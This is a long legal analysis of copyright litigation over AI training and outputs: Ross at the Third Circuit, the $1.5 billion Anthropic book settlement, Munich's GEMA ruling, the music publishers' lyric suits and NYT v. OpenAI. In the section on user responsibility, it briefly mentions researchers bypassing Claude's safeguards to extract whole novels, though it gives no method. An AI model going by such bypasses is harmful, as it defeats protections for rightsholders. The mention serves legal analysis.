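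On 29 September, the three judges ruled for Thomson Reuters. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had compared its product directly with Westlaw in advertising, its executives hoped that customers would switch, and some law firms did. The court held that Ross had aspired to compete directly and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

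Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, observes that the judges cared less about the model itself than about its purpose. Ross's software turned headnotes into numerical patterns, and no customer ever read a headnote. The court still compared the headnotes' purpose with that of the finished product, and the two were nearly the same.

The ruling drew criticism on copyrightability as well as fair use. Authors Alliance argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a sentence if its idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Many legal rules do allow little variation in wording, but the 2,243 headnotes were the ones that differed most from the opinions they summarized, which makes it harder to argue that the editors had no choice of words.

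#### From the Third Circuit to the Supreme Court

Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026 (Faisal, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, 2026). Ross's lawyers say the company will now petition the Supreme Court, a plan it had already announced in early October (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review*, 2026).

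The usual deadline is 90 days after the refusal, which would be 2 March 2027, though a justice can extend it. The Court hears only a small fraction of the cases parties bring to it. Ross can argue that the question is important and that trial judges disagree about it. But no other federal appeals court has reached a conflicting decision on AI training, and the Delaware case is not finished. The case also concerns a search tool that predates the widespread use of chatbots, so it would be poorly suited to setting a rule about generative AI. If the Court refuses, the Third Circuit's ruling stands.

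### Do lost license fees count as harm?

The Third Circuit and the two California judges disagree most clearly about whether the fees developers might have paid for training data count as market harm. Every unlicensed use deprives the rightsholder of a possible fee, so if courts always counted that fee, the fourth factor would weigh against every defendant. Chhabria was troubled by the circularity of this reasoning, which assumes that the use needed a license when that is what has to be proved.

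American courts have usually dealt with the problem by counting fees from only some markets. In 1994 a federal appeals court in New York held that Texaco's photocopying of journal articles for its scientists was not fair use, partly because publishers already had a practical way to sell permission to photocopy. The court counted fees from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop.

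The Third Circuit took a broad view of what counts as such a market. Mills quotes its finding that the market for licensing headnotes as AI training text "is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters had not licensed its headnotes to other AI companies, but it used them to train its own products. The judges held that the lack of outside licenses did not disprove the market.

Mills goes too far in concluding that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court also relied on the direct competition between two products with nearly the same purpose, and a market for licenses is only part of one fair use factor. A developer with a very different product could still win even if the court counted lost licensing fees against it.

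Even so, the reasoning could help authors and publishers a good deal, because each license that an AI company buys is further evidence of a market. Developers who pay for some data to reduce their legal risk may weaken their defense for the data they did not pay for. The California judges avoided this result by refusing to count the market for training data. Neither position is obviously wrong. The Third Circuit's position has more support in the older photocopying case, but it is more likely to be circular, especially if the rightsholder is the only user of its own data.

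### What the appeal means for chatbots

The Third Circuit did not decide whether training a generative model can be fair use. According to Mills, the judges noted that Ross's system "cannot generate original expression", so a chatbot developer could still argue that its product is different.

Whether that difference helps developers is disputed. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) takes the view of its publisher, the rightsholders' group Copyright Alliance, that it does not. There is a good argument for this view, because Ross lost even though Ross's outputs were less of a problem than a chatbot's. Its software showed users only court opinions, which are in the public domain, whereas a chatbot can produce text that competes directly with its training data and sometimes copies it.

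Developers can argue that a general chatbot has no single purpose to compare with a book's. Ross copied legal summaries to sell legal research. OpenAI and Anthropic copied novels, manuals and web pages to build products that answer questions about nearly anything. Most uses of these products have little to do with reading a particular novel, so the purposes differ much more than in *Ross*.

The Ross ruling therefore poses the greatest legal risk to specialized products. A company that trained a legal chatbot on Westlaw's headnotes would be in almost the same position as Ross, even if the chatbot wrote its own answers. A company that trained a news-summarizing chatbot on newspaper articles would be in a fairly similar position. A company whose coding assistant happened to have a cookbook in its training data would have little in common with Ross. Law360 reports that copyright lawyers expected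 parties in other AI suits to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately.

The federal government's view may also become relevant, because the Supreme Court often asks the Justice Department for its opinion before deciding whether to take a case. During the appeal, Ross pointed the judges to a department statement on AI, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defense (Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*).

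### Is training fair use?

After June 2025, people often summarized the two California rulings by saying that American courts had found AI training to be fair use. The three trial rulings compare as follows.

| Factor | *Bartz*, training only | *Kadrey* | *Ross*, trial court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Favors Anthropic: exceedingly transformative | Favors Meta: highly transformative | Favors Thomson Reuters: commercial, with a similar purpose |
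| Nature of the work | Favors the authors | Favors the authors | Favors Ross: little creativity |
| Amount used | Favors Anthropic | Favors Meta | Favors Ross: users never saw the headnotes |
| Effect on the market | Favors Anthropic | Favors Meta, for lack of evidence | Favors Thomson Reuters |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

The second factor did not change the outcome in any of the cases. The side it favored lost every time.

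The third factor is the amount of the work copied. Anthropic and Meta copied entire books, which would normally count against them. Alsup and Chhabria accepted this because models learn better from complete, well-written texts and because the public did not receive the books. Bibas likewise excused Ross's copying of whole headnotes because the public did not receive them. A developer whose model reproduces a work for its users would lose much of that justification.

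Reciting would also weaken a fair use defense on the other important factors. A chatbot that supplies song lyrics on request serves the same purpose as a lyrics website, which makes the use less transformative under *Warhol*, and it can take visitors and license fees away from such sites. Memorization was a side issue in the California cases only because the plaintiffs had so little evidence of it. With the evidence GEMA had in Munich, the same judges might well have reached a different result under the same law.

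The short version also leaves out how the developer got the books. Alsup doubted that any later use could excuse piracy. In his order, quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), he called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if a company immediately used the pirated copies for training and then discarded them. He did not decide the case on that rule, since Anthropic had kept its copies, but a developer who relies on *Bartz* for training on pirated books has to explain why that passage should not apply.

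Finally, the rulings cover only a small part of AI training. Two concern books and one concerns legal summaries, and all three depend on what the parties could prove before trial. Licensing and competition from AI may be quite different in the markets for music, photographs and news. The Munich court applied American fair use law to music in *GEMA v Suno* in 2026, but its view of that law does not bind American judges. For generative models, American developers have two favorable trial-court rulings, both from the same courthouse, and the judge in one of them expected developers to lose most such cases.

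## Pirated sources, the Anthropic settlement and licenses

Anthropic won its ruling on training in June 2025, and by the end of August it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, mainly over how it had obtained its books.

### Why Alsup judged the library separately

In early 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded the pirated book collection Books3. That June he took at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in his 2025 fair use order in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*.

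Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for one purpose, training, and that this purpose justified every step. Alsup noted that the company had trained models on selections from the books but kept every book, including those it had decided never to use for training. Hundreds of engineers could open the files and copy them for other uses. He concluded that Anthropic had built a general research library, which served the same purpose as one it could have paid for. He found that all four fair use factors went against the company and that the pirated copies had displaced demand for the authors' books "copy for copy".

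Anthropic replied that it could have borrowed the books or bought them secondhand, in which case the authors would have earned nothing either. Alsup answered that it had done neither. The fourth factor also requires a court to ask what would happen if everyone could do the same, and Anthropic's own lawyer had conceded that letting researchers take any textbook they wanted would destroy academic publishing. The secondhand argument is also weak because someone once paid for every used book, while a pirate site can supply unlimited copies of a single file.

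Alsup's ruling also depended on gaps in the evidence, which he held against Anthropic because the company had to prove fair use. Anthropic had handed over a spreadsheet showing what it had used to train various models, then withdrawn it. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria was more lenient about pirate sources. He assessed Meta's downloads in light of their eventual purpose, training, so the source did not by itself defeat fair use. In Europe, the source matters from the start because the TDM exception requires lawful access.

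Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library and the damages. Anthropic had later bought printed copies of many of the same books. He said this would not excuse the piracy but might reduce the damages.

### From six books to 482,460

A pirated novel may cost its author only a few dollars in lost royalties, but American law lets many copyright owners claim statutory damages without proving any loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, however many copies were made, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

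The pirated collections contained six books by the three authors who had sued, so Anthropic would have owed them at most $900,000. In July 2025, however, Alsup certified a class action on behalf of everyone who owned the rights to certain books from LibGen and PiLiMi.

To be included in the class, a book needed an ISBN or an Amazon identification number (ASIN), and its owner had to have registered the copyright in time. LibGen and PiLiMi came with catalogs of titles, authors and identification numbers, so lawyers could match the files to copyright registrations. The registrations served as evidence of ownership and made statutory damages available for every book in the class. After removing duplicates and books that did not qualify, the lawyers reduced more than seven million pirated copies to a list of 482,460 works.

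Multiplying that number by the statutory amounts shows why Anthropic had reason to avoid a trial:

| Basis | Per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for ordinary infringement | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement, before fees | About $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum for ordinary infringement | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for willful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

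Alsup's order put Anthropic's annual revenue at over $1 billion, so even the minimum would have been a heavy burden. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* calls this "bet-the-company" litigation and gives that as the reason Anthropic settled after winning on training. The company also faced damaging evidence on willfulness. According to the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", and the company had kept its pirated books after legal concerns made it wary of training on them. Alsup did not base his fair use ruling on bad faith, but noted that it would matter when a jury decided whether the infringement was willful.

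The authors had reasons to settle too. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the certification of the class. If the court had reversed it, most authors would have had to sue on their own. Alsup thought they had a strong case on the downloads but could still lose, and judges have questioned whether enormous statutory awards to a large class are constitutional. The settlement is about 2% of the theoretical maximum of $72 billion, but the authors were never likely to win that much and keep it through every appeal. The settlement is also four times the statutory minimum, which Alsup described as the most common award in copyright cases.

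### The terms

The Anthropic settlement is now fixed at $1.5 billion plus interest, although accounts differ on whether $1.5 billion was a minimum or a maximum. It was a minimum when the lawyers presented the deal in September 2025, as IPWatchdog's *Anthropic to Pay Largest Publicly Reported Copyright Settlement in History* (2025) reported from their filing. The list of books was still unfinished, and the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) required Anthropic to pay another $3,000 for each work added above 500,000. The final list stayed below that number, so the increase never applied. The shorter list did not reduce the payment either, and Anthropic gets nothing back if owners fail to claim.

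In return, the class gave up its claims over Anthropic's past downloading, scanning, storage and use of the listed books, including their use in AI training. This covers conduct up to 25 August 2025. Rightsholders can still sue over:

- anything Claude produces, whether before or after the settlement;
- any copying after 25 August 2025, including for training;
- books that are not on the list, even if Anthropic downloaded them;
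- copying by other companies.

Anthropic also had to destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, and every copy of them, within 30 days of the final judgment. It may keep files it needs for other legal proceedings, as well as its scans of purchased books.

The agreement does not require Anthropic to delete any model, although a model that had memorized a pirated novel might count as a copy of it under the Munich court's reasoning. Anthropic states in the agreement that it trained none of its commercially released language models on any part of LibGen or PiLiMi. The statement does not cover Books3 or models used only internally. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained various models on parts of all three collections. Both can be true only if the models trained on LibGen and PiLiMi were never released commercially. Press accounts often omit this. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B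 Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train* (2026) describes the payment as following the use of pirated copies to train the Claude chatbot, which is more than Anthropic admitted in the agreement.

### Approval, objections and fees

A judge must approve a class settlement because it binds people who never took part in the negotiations. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025 and later retired. His successor, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, held a hearing on 14 May 2026 but did not approve the deal right away. Ars Technica's *Anthropic's $1.5B copyright settlement is getting messy as judge delays approval* (2026) reported that she first wanted responses to the objectors, who thought the lawyers' fees were far too high and the payments to authors a "pittance".

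Judge Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works. The court had received 54 objections or comments, and rightsholders had withdrawn only 1,802 works by the deadline. Many objectors wanted more money and pointed to the $150,000 maximum. Martínez-Olguín replied that they had not realistically weighed the risks of a trial. Others asked for a licensing scheme, for Claude to name its sources, or for a ban on training with scanned books. She held that these demands went beyond the settlement.

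Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class. Many of them held rights to books that Anthropic had downloaded but that were not on the list, often because nobody had registered the copyright in time. The judge ruled that outsiders could not object, but noted that they kept their claims. Those claims may be of little practical use, because an author generally cannot get statutory damages without timely registration, and the provable loss from one pirated copy would rarely pay for a lawsuit.

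The objectors had more success on fees. The lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund, or $300 million, then reduced their request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101.6 million, or nearly 6.8% of the fund. She calculated the value of their hours at their usual rates, $27.1 million, and multiplied it by 3.75 to reflect the result and the risk of losing. Two groups of law firms that she excluded from the award have appealed, but Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) says these appeals concern only fees and do not delay payments to authors.

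By September, owners had claimed 449,731 works. After fees and expenses, about $1.378 billion of the original $1.5 billion remains, or roughly $3,063 per claimed work before interest. Anthropic pays into the fund in stages, so owners receive the money in installments, the first of which is about $2,203.56 per work. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the week of 23 November 2026 as the expected date for the first installment, and *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported that week that payments had started. Anthropic had until September 2027 to pay the last $450 million, but under the agreement a stock market listing that raised at least $10 billion would bring the deadline forward. According to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), the company's November listing met that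 condition, and the money is now due within 30 days.

Many authors will receive only half of these amounts, because the default for most books with a publishing contract still in force is an equal split between author and publisher. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that the publisher Bloomsbury, with 14,087 listed titles, could receive about $21 million, and describes considerable anger among authors. It also reports that about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own suits. They include the novelist Laura Esquivel, whom Martínez-Olguín allowed to withdraw after the deadline because a stroke had delayed her request.

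### Damages, a settlement and a license

Anthropic's settlement payment did not buy permission to train on anything, so it is misleading for Faisal to describe the settlement as putting a price of about $3,000 per book on the pirated text used to train Claude.

Damages compensate for past infringement. No court ordered Anthropic to pay any, because the case settled before the trial that would have set an amount.

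A settlement is a contract to end a dispute and sets no precedent. The two sides negotiated the $3,000 figure when both feared losing. Lawyers in other cases will surely still mention it when they negotiate.

The agreement expressly grants Anthropic no license, meaning no permission for future use. Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms for the class, made the same point in its announcement of the deal, *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). If Anthropic wants to train a new model on Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*, it could buy a copy and rely on fair use, as it did before, or ask for a license. If it has no license, Bartz remains free to sue over the new copying.

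The settlement therefore shows little about whether training requires permission. Frankfurt Kurnit's *what you need to know about the anthropic ai copyright settlement* notes that it does not affect Anthropic's ability to train on lawfully acquired works. The settlement also shows how expensive piracy can be when an American class action seeks statutory damages. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often used ones, so a lawful copy probably cost it a tiny fraction of $3,000. The obvious lesson for a developer is to buy and scan books. That would do little for authors, who earn nothing from secondhand sales.

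### Meta's downloads

Anthropic's settlement also covers claims about uploading, which remain open against Meta. Meta obtained many of its books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. While the software downloads a book, it can also send the pieces it already has to other users. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* accuse Meta of distributing their books this way.

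Chhabria's fair use ruling did not settle the claim over Meta's uploads. American law gives authors a right over distribution as well as copying, and a company can infringe the distribution right even if its own copy was lawful. Fair use is also harder to argue for the uploads, because sending parts of a novel to strangers does not train a model and helps other people get the book for free, though Meta could argue that the uploads were a technical side effect of getting its training data.

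*Kadrey* involves only 13 authors, so the money at stake is small by comparison. But a finding that Meta distributed the books would give other rightsholders a claim that does not depend on whether training is fair use.

### Licenses and payment rights

Some AI companies pay for permission. According to Alsup's order, in spring 2024 Anthropic sent major publishers an email or two about licensing books for training, then let the conversations lapse and bought printed copies instead. Another large technology company soon reached a deal with a major publisher. Later that year HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 per title for a three-year license to an AI company, and the publisher would receive the same amount. The $5,000 total is more than Anthropic paid per work to settle piracy claims, although the license covers only books whose authors agreed.

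GEMA wants a continuing share of revenue. Under the license model it presented in September 2024, the provider of a music generator would pay 30% of its net income from the service, and songwriters would also share in what the generated music earns later. In July 2026 GEMA added a dataset called PLAI to its licensing efforts. The Munich judgment gives GEMA some leverage in license negotiations, but less than a ruling that all training needs a license would have given it. A developer that could reliably prevent memorization would have less reason to pay.

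Warner Music's agreement with Suno, announced in November 2025, combined a settlement with a license. Warner dropped its lawsuit, and Suno agreed to replace its existing models with new ones trained on licensed music. Artists can choose whether their names and voices may be used in songs that users generate. Deals like this one cover both past copying and future use, whereas the Anthropic settlement deliberately left out future use. They also depend on the rightsholder having enough bargaining power to get good terms. Musicians have resisted these deals, and some have sued over them.

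Two proposals by European scholars, neither of which is law, would create a statutory right to payment that does not depend on bargaining. In 2023, Martin Senftleben proposed a levy on AI systems whose output can replace human work, with collecting societies distributing the money. In 2024, Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia suggested that the law should permit training on protected works but require developers to pay the authors.

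A payment right could help small publishers and little-known songwriters who cannot afford to opt out. It would also give developers legal certainty, because they could train without finding and negotiating with every rightsholder. But under a scheme like Geiger and Iaia's, authors would lose the power to refuse, and someone would have to divide the money among millions of works whose influence on a model is hard to measure. The Anthropic settlement avoided that problem by paying the same amount for every book, which was reasonable for pirated copies but would be a crude way to pay for training.

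## Copied text in outputs and who is liable for it

The Anthropic settlement left authors free to sue over Claude's outputs. Music publishers had been suing over them since October 2023 because Claude could reproduce their lyrics. Their case and the second part of the Munich injunction both raise the question of whether the company that runs a chatbot or the user who asks for a lyric is the one who copies it.

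### Why the Munich court held OpenAI responsible

OpenAI argued that the user makes the copy. According to LG München I, the company said that its models are not databases of stored texts, that the prompt always shapes the answer, and that an operator cannot know in advance what a model will write.

GEMA replied that ChatGPT is not a neutral copying service like an online video recorder. OpenAI had selected the training texts, designed the training and chosen the filters, so it had far more influence over the answers than a recording service has over what its customers record.

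The judges asked who had control over the infringing act and found that OpenAI did. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), they reasoned that OpenAI operated the models, chose the lyrics as training data and was responsible for the models' architecture and any memorization. They also reasoned that GEMA's prompts were simple and that the models generated the specific content of the answers.

The simplicity of the prompts is the most convincing of these reasons. Someone using a photocopier supplies the song, whereas GEMA's lawyers gave ChatGPT little more than a title and got the chorus back. OpenAI may not have known what any particular answer would contain, but it had trained the models on the lyrics and advertised the chatbot with the words "Get answers".

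A user can still become responsible. The judges accepted that an operator may lose control if the user "provokes" an output, but found that simple prompts do not provoke one. The researchers who bypassed Claude's safeguards to extract whole novels probably did provoke the outputs. Responsibility is harder to assign when a user pastes in one verse of a song and the model supplies the next.

### Prompts written for a lawsuit

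Claimants usually have to generate the infringing answers themselves, because they cannot see other people's conversations. AI companies object that these tests do not show what ordinary users do. OpenAI raised this objection in Munich, and Anthropic argues that agents of the publishers suing it prompted many of the outputs in that case.

The publishers answer that a company infringes even if the copy goes to a claimant's investigator. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) cites several American rulings to support this. In one, about a streaming device, a judge found that the investigator's repeated access to films was enough to show that the device's users had access to them too.

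Tests in which lawyers plainly ask a chatbot for a lyric are good evidence that it will supply the lyric to anyone, since a fan could ask the same question, but they don't measure how many people ask. GEMA only needed to show that the chatbot would supply the lyrics to get its injunction, though the number of copies will matter when a court calculates damages. In the United States, the number of copies can affect liability itself, because the fourth fair use factor concerns harm to the market, and a few answers seen only by lawyers would not replace many sales.

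### Direct and secondary liability in American law

American law distinguishes the direct infringer, who makes or distributes the copy, from others who may be liable for what that person did. Direct infringers are liable even if they did not know they were infringing. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains the two forms of secondary liability:

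- **Vicarious liability** applies to a company that profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. It does not have to know about the infringement. Courts have used this rule against the owner of a venue where musicians performed songs without a license.
- **Contributory liability** applies to a company that intentionally brings about someone else's infringement.

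The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability on 25 March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading pirated music, and a jury had awarded music companies $1 billion. The Court held that a company is contributorily liable only if it induces infringement or provides a service tailored to it, even if it knows about the infringement. A general chatbot has many lawful uses, so a contributory claim over its outputs now looks weak unless the developer encouraged people to ask for protected text.

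The Court did not review vicarious liability. An appeals court had already cleared Cox on that point because its customers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. By the same reasoning, a vicarious claim would be weak against a developer that sells chatbot subscriptions at a fixed price and stronger against one that charges for each request.

A rightsholder needs neither theory if the developer is the direct infringer. For direct infringement, federal courts in California require "volitional conduct", meaning roughly that the defendant itself caused the copying, for example by selecting the material. This requirement is close to the Munich judges' test of control, and the two sides make much the same arguments about both tests.

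### *Concord v. Anthropic*

The music publishing companies of Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic over the lyrics of 499 songs. They accused Anthropic of direct, contributory and vicarious infringement, and of removing copyright management information, such as the names of a song's writer and owner.

#### The rulings

In January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement requiring Anthropic to keep its "guardrails", which are meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics. In March she denied the publishers a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a case is decided. Her reason was that money could make up for any harm, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*.

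That month she also dismissed every claim except direct infringement, but let the publishers revise them. *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) explains that the publishers had not identified any users who had infringed, and had not shown that Anthropic knew of such infringement or had removed copyright information on purpose.

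The revised claims survived in October 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) states that the judge found the publishers had plausibly alleged that Anthropic knew its users were generating lyrics. Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* overstates the ruling by saying she found that the guardrails proved this knowledge. At that stage, a judge decides only whether a claim is plausible.

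Under her reasoning, developers who installed a filter could create evidence against themselves. *Cox* removed much of that problem five months later by holding that knowledge alone is not enough for secondary liability. According to Anthropic, the publishers dropped both secondary claims in April 2026, less than four weeks after *Cox*. If so, their claim over outputs depends entirely on Judge Lee finding that Anthropic itself makes the copies.

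#### The evidence

The publishers asked for summary judgment in March 2026. Their investigation had found that Claude reproduced all 499 lyrics word for word, or nearly so, when asked directly. It also reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of other prompts, even when nobody had specifically asked for them. The publishers argue that Anthropic initiated the copying by selecting the lyrics for training, and that blaming users would punish them for copies they had not requested and could not control.

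The publishers also want to show that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that it could supply them. Music Business Worldwide's *Infringement on a massive scale* describes their allegation that human reviewers comparing Claude's answers during development preferred accurate copies of protected lyrics to inaccurate ones. An internal memo from August 2023 stated that models like Claude "memorize A LOT". Under *Warhol*, this could be the publishers' most valuable evidence, because it concerns the purpose of the training.

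Anthropic filed its own motion for summary judgment in April. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarizes the company's position that the lyrics were collected along with other web text, that training on them was transformative, and that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer. Anthropic also says it has long had guardrails and later strengthened them, while the publishers say it added them only after the lawsuit and that they still let some lyrics through.

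The publishers have a weaker case on market dilution. They argue that AI-written lyrics flood streaming services and compete with human songwriters, but Anthropic quotes Universal telling investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue".

Judge Lee heard both motions on 21 October 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she appeared open to Anthropic's defense and thought AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. At a second hearing nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She had not ruled by then. Her difficulty is understandable, because an exact copy of a lyric, a version with a few changed lines and a new song in the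 same style raise different legal questions.

#### Larger suits over lyrics

Anthropic would owe about $75 million for 499 songs at $150,000 per work, the maximum for willful infringement. The publishers' second suit covers more than 20,000 songs, seeks about $3 billion, and also names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A federal judge in California dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei on 4 November 2026 but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

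On 23 October, two days after the first hearing before Judge Lee, the owners of Elvis Presley's music sued Anthropic in San Francisco for about $50 million over 274 songs, including "Can't Help Falling in Love". 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 엘비스 노래 274곡도 AI 학습에?* describes their claim that Anthropic kept a permanent store of lyrics and copied from it for each new model. They also object that when users asked Claude to rework a song, it kept the structure and chorus and changed only some of the wording. Anthropic disputes the claims and says it will defend itself. Reworked songs are the kind of output that Judge Lee thought might be fair use, although a version that keeps the chorus should be harder to defend than a looser mixture.

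#### Compared with the Munich case

| Point | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *Concord v. Anthropic* |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine German lyrics | Lyrics of 499 songs |
| Evidence | GEMA's lawyers asked for songs by title | The publishers' investigators asked for each lyric and also tried indirect requests |
| Who makes the copy in an answer | OpenAI | Undecided |
| Altered lyrics | Infringe if the original remains recognizable | Undecided; the judge suggested that mash-ups may be fair use |
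| Main defense for training | TDM exception, which does not cover memorized lyrics | Fair use, undecided |
| Filters | OpenAI's measures did not stop the nine lyrics | Anthropic agreed to maintain its guardrails |
| Injunction | Granted in the judgment | Preliminary injunction refused |

The last row makes the difference look larger than it is. The Munich court issued its injunction after finding infringement, while Judge Lee had to decide whether the publishers needed protection before infringement had been established. If the publishers win, they can ask for a permanent injunction.

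More importantly, Judge Lee, unlike the Munich judges, would still have to consider fair use after finding that the developer made the copies. That defense looks weak when a model supplies a complete lyric on request. Amodei testified that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because doing so is against the law.

### *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 over the use of millions of its articles. Its complaint quoted long passages that GPT-4 had reproduced almost word for word, including parts of a prize-winning 2019 investigation of lending in New York's taxi industry.

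OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* calls the results "forced regurgitation" and says that people do not use ChatGPT this way. The objection is stronger here than in Munich because many of the newspaper's prompts contained the opening of an article and let the model continue it, whereas GEMA's contained no lyrics. Someone who can paste in the start of an article may already have access to the rest. The results are still strong evidence of memorization, as the lyrics were in Munich.

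Evidence from real use could settle how common such outputs are. OpenAI failed to keep the 20 million ChatGPT conversations from the publishers and has made them available with personal details removed. It had said that 99.99% of them were irrelevant, which would leave about 2,000 that might matter.

The court has also narrowed the case, dismissing some of the newspaper's claims in April 2025 and more on 6 August 2026. In August 2025 the *Times* was pursuing a contributory claim over users who generate infringing text, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Push for Records on Times' Use of ChatGPT Tool* (2025). *Cox* has since made such claims much harder to win.

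Both sides filed their arguments on fair use in September 2026. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that OpenAI relied on *Bartz* and *Kadrey* and on studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace the newspaper's work. The *Times* argues that those rulings do not apply because the authors in California had not shown that AI outputs competed with their books. The evidence on this point is contested, and OpenAI says the plaintiffs withdrew one of their key studies in October after it complained that their lawyers had paid for the study without saying so.

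### The US government's brief

On 1 September 2026 the federal government filed a statement supporting OpenAI in the New York Times copyright case. The government is not a party, but federal law lets the Justice Department submit a statement in any case where the United States has an interest. Sag notes that it does not need the court's permission. The statement does not bind the judge. The Star's *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case* (2026) says this was apparently the government's first intervention in an AI training case.

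The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training and outputs are separate uses, and that a court must judge each on its own. It describes training as highly transformative because its purpose is to build a model that learns patterns in language, while people read articles for information or pleasure. It also argues that training cannot replace the newspaper, because training by itself shows no text to the public.

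The department makes no such general claim for outputs. It accepts that an answer may not be transformative if the model "reconstructs and disseminates an original copyrighted work" and says courts can assess such outputs case by case. In a footnote, it adds that a "tiny sliver of anomalous reconstructive outputs" would not justify a remedy that threatens training or outputs in general.

The department also rejects the theory of market dilution. An article that a chatbot writes without copying protected expression may compete with the *Times*, but the department argues that copyright does not protect against such competition. It compares training to the young Joan Didion typing out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. This comparison is better than Judge Alsup's about readers, because Didion made copies. But it does not address Judge Chhabria's point about scale,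 since Didion could not produce thousands of competing stories in a day.

Much of the rest of the brief is about policy. The department warns that compulsory licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage and favor the largest developers, which could afford the fees, and old media companies, which would collect them. A *Times* spokesperson accused the administration of siding with a handful of hugely valuable companies. Sag broadly agrees with the brief but has some reservations.

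The weakest part of the brief is its strict separation of training from outputs. *Warhol* requires a court to examine each use, but the purpose of a training copy depends partly on what the developer is building. Four weeks after the government filed its brief, the Third Circuit judged Ross's copying partly by the purpose of its finished product. The publishers in *Concord* have evidence that Anthropic may have wanted Claude to produce accurate lyrics. If they prove that it did, a judge could hardly ignore that aim when deciding why Anthropic copied the lyrics.

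The brief focuses on copying during training and does not address how OpenAI obtained the articles or whether a memorized article in the weights is a copy. A judge could accept all of its arguments about training and still hold OpenAI liable for answers that reproduce the newspaper's text.

### What a working filter changes

In Germany, OpenAI could comply with the second part of the injunction by filtering out the nine lyrics and recognizable variations on them, but a filter would not satisfy the first part, which concerns the weights. Having a filter also does not by itself protect an operator. OpenAI told the Munich court that it had many measures to prevent such outputs, but ordinary questions still produced them.

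A better filter could also shift responsibility to the user. If only elaborate prompts got past it, the operator could argue that the user had provoked the output. Advocate General Szpunar's opinion supports a similar argument for press articles.

American developers gain more from a filter, because it can help defend the training as well as the outputs, as Anthropic's did in *Bartz*. A filter also weakens the case for an injunction and gives the developer evidence that it does not intend its users to infringe. But it does not undo earlier copying. If Judge Lee finds that Anthropic infringed the publishers' rights through Claude's answers before it strengthened its guardrails, the company could owe damages for those answers even if Claude no longer reproduces lyrics.

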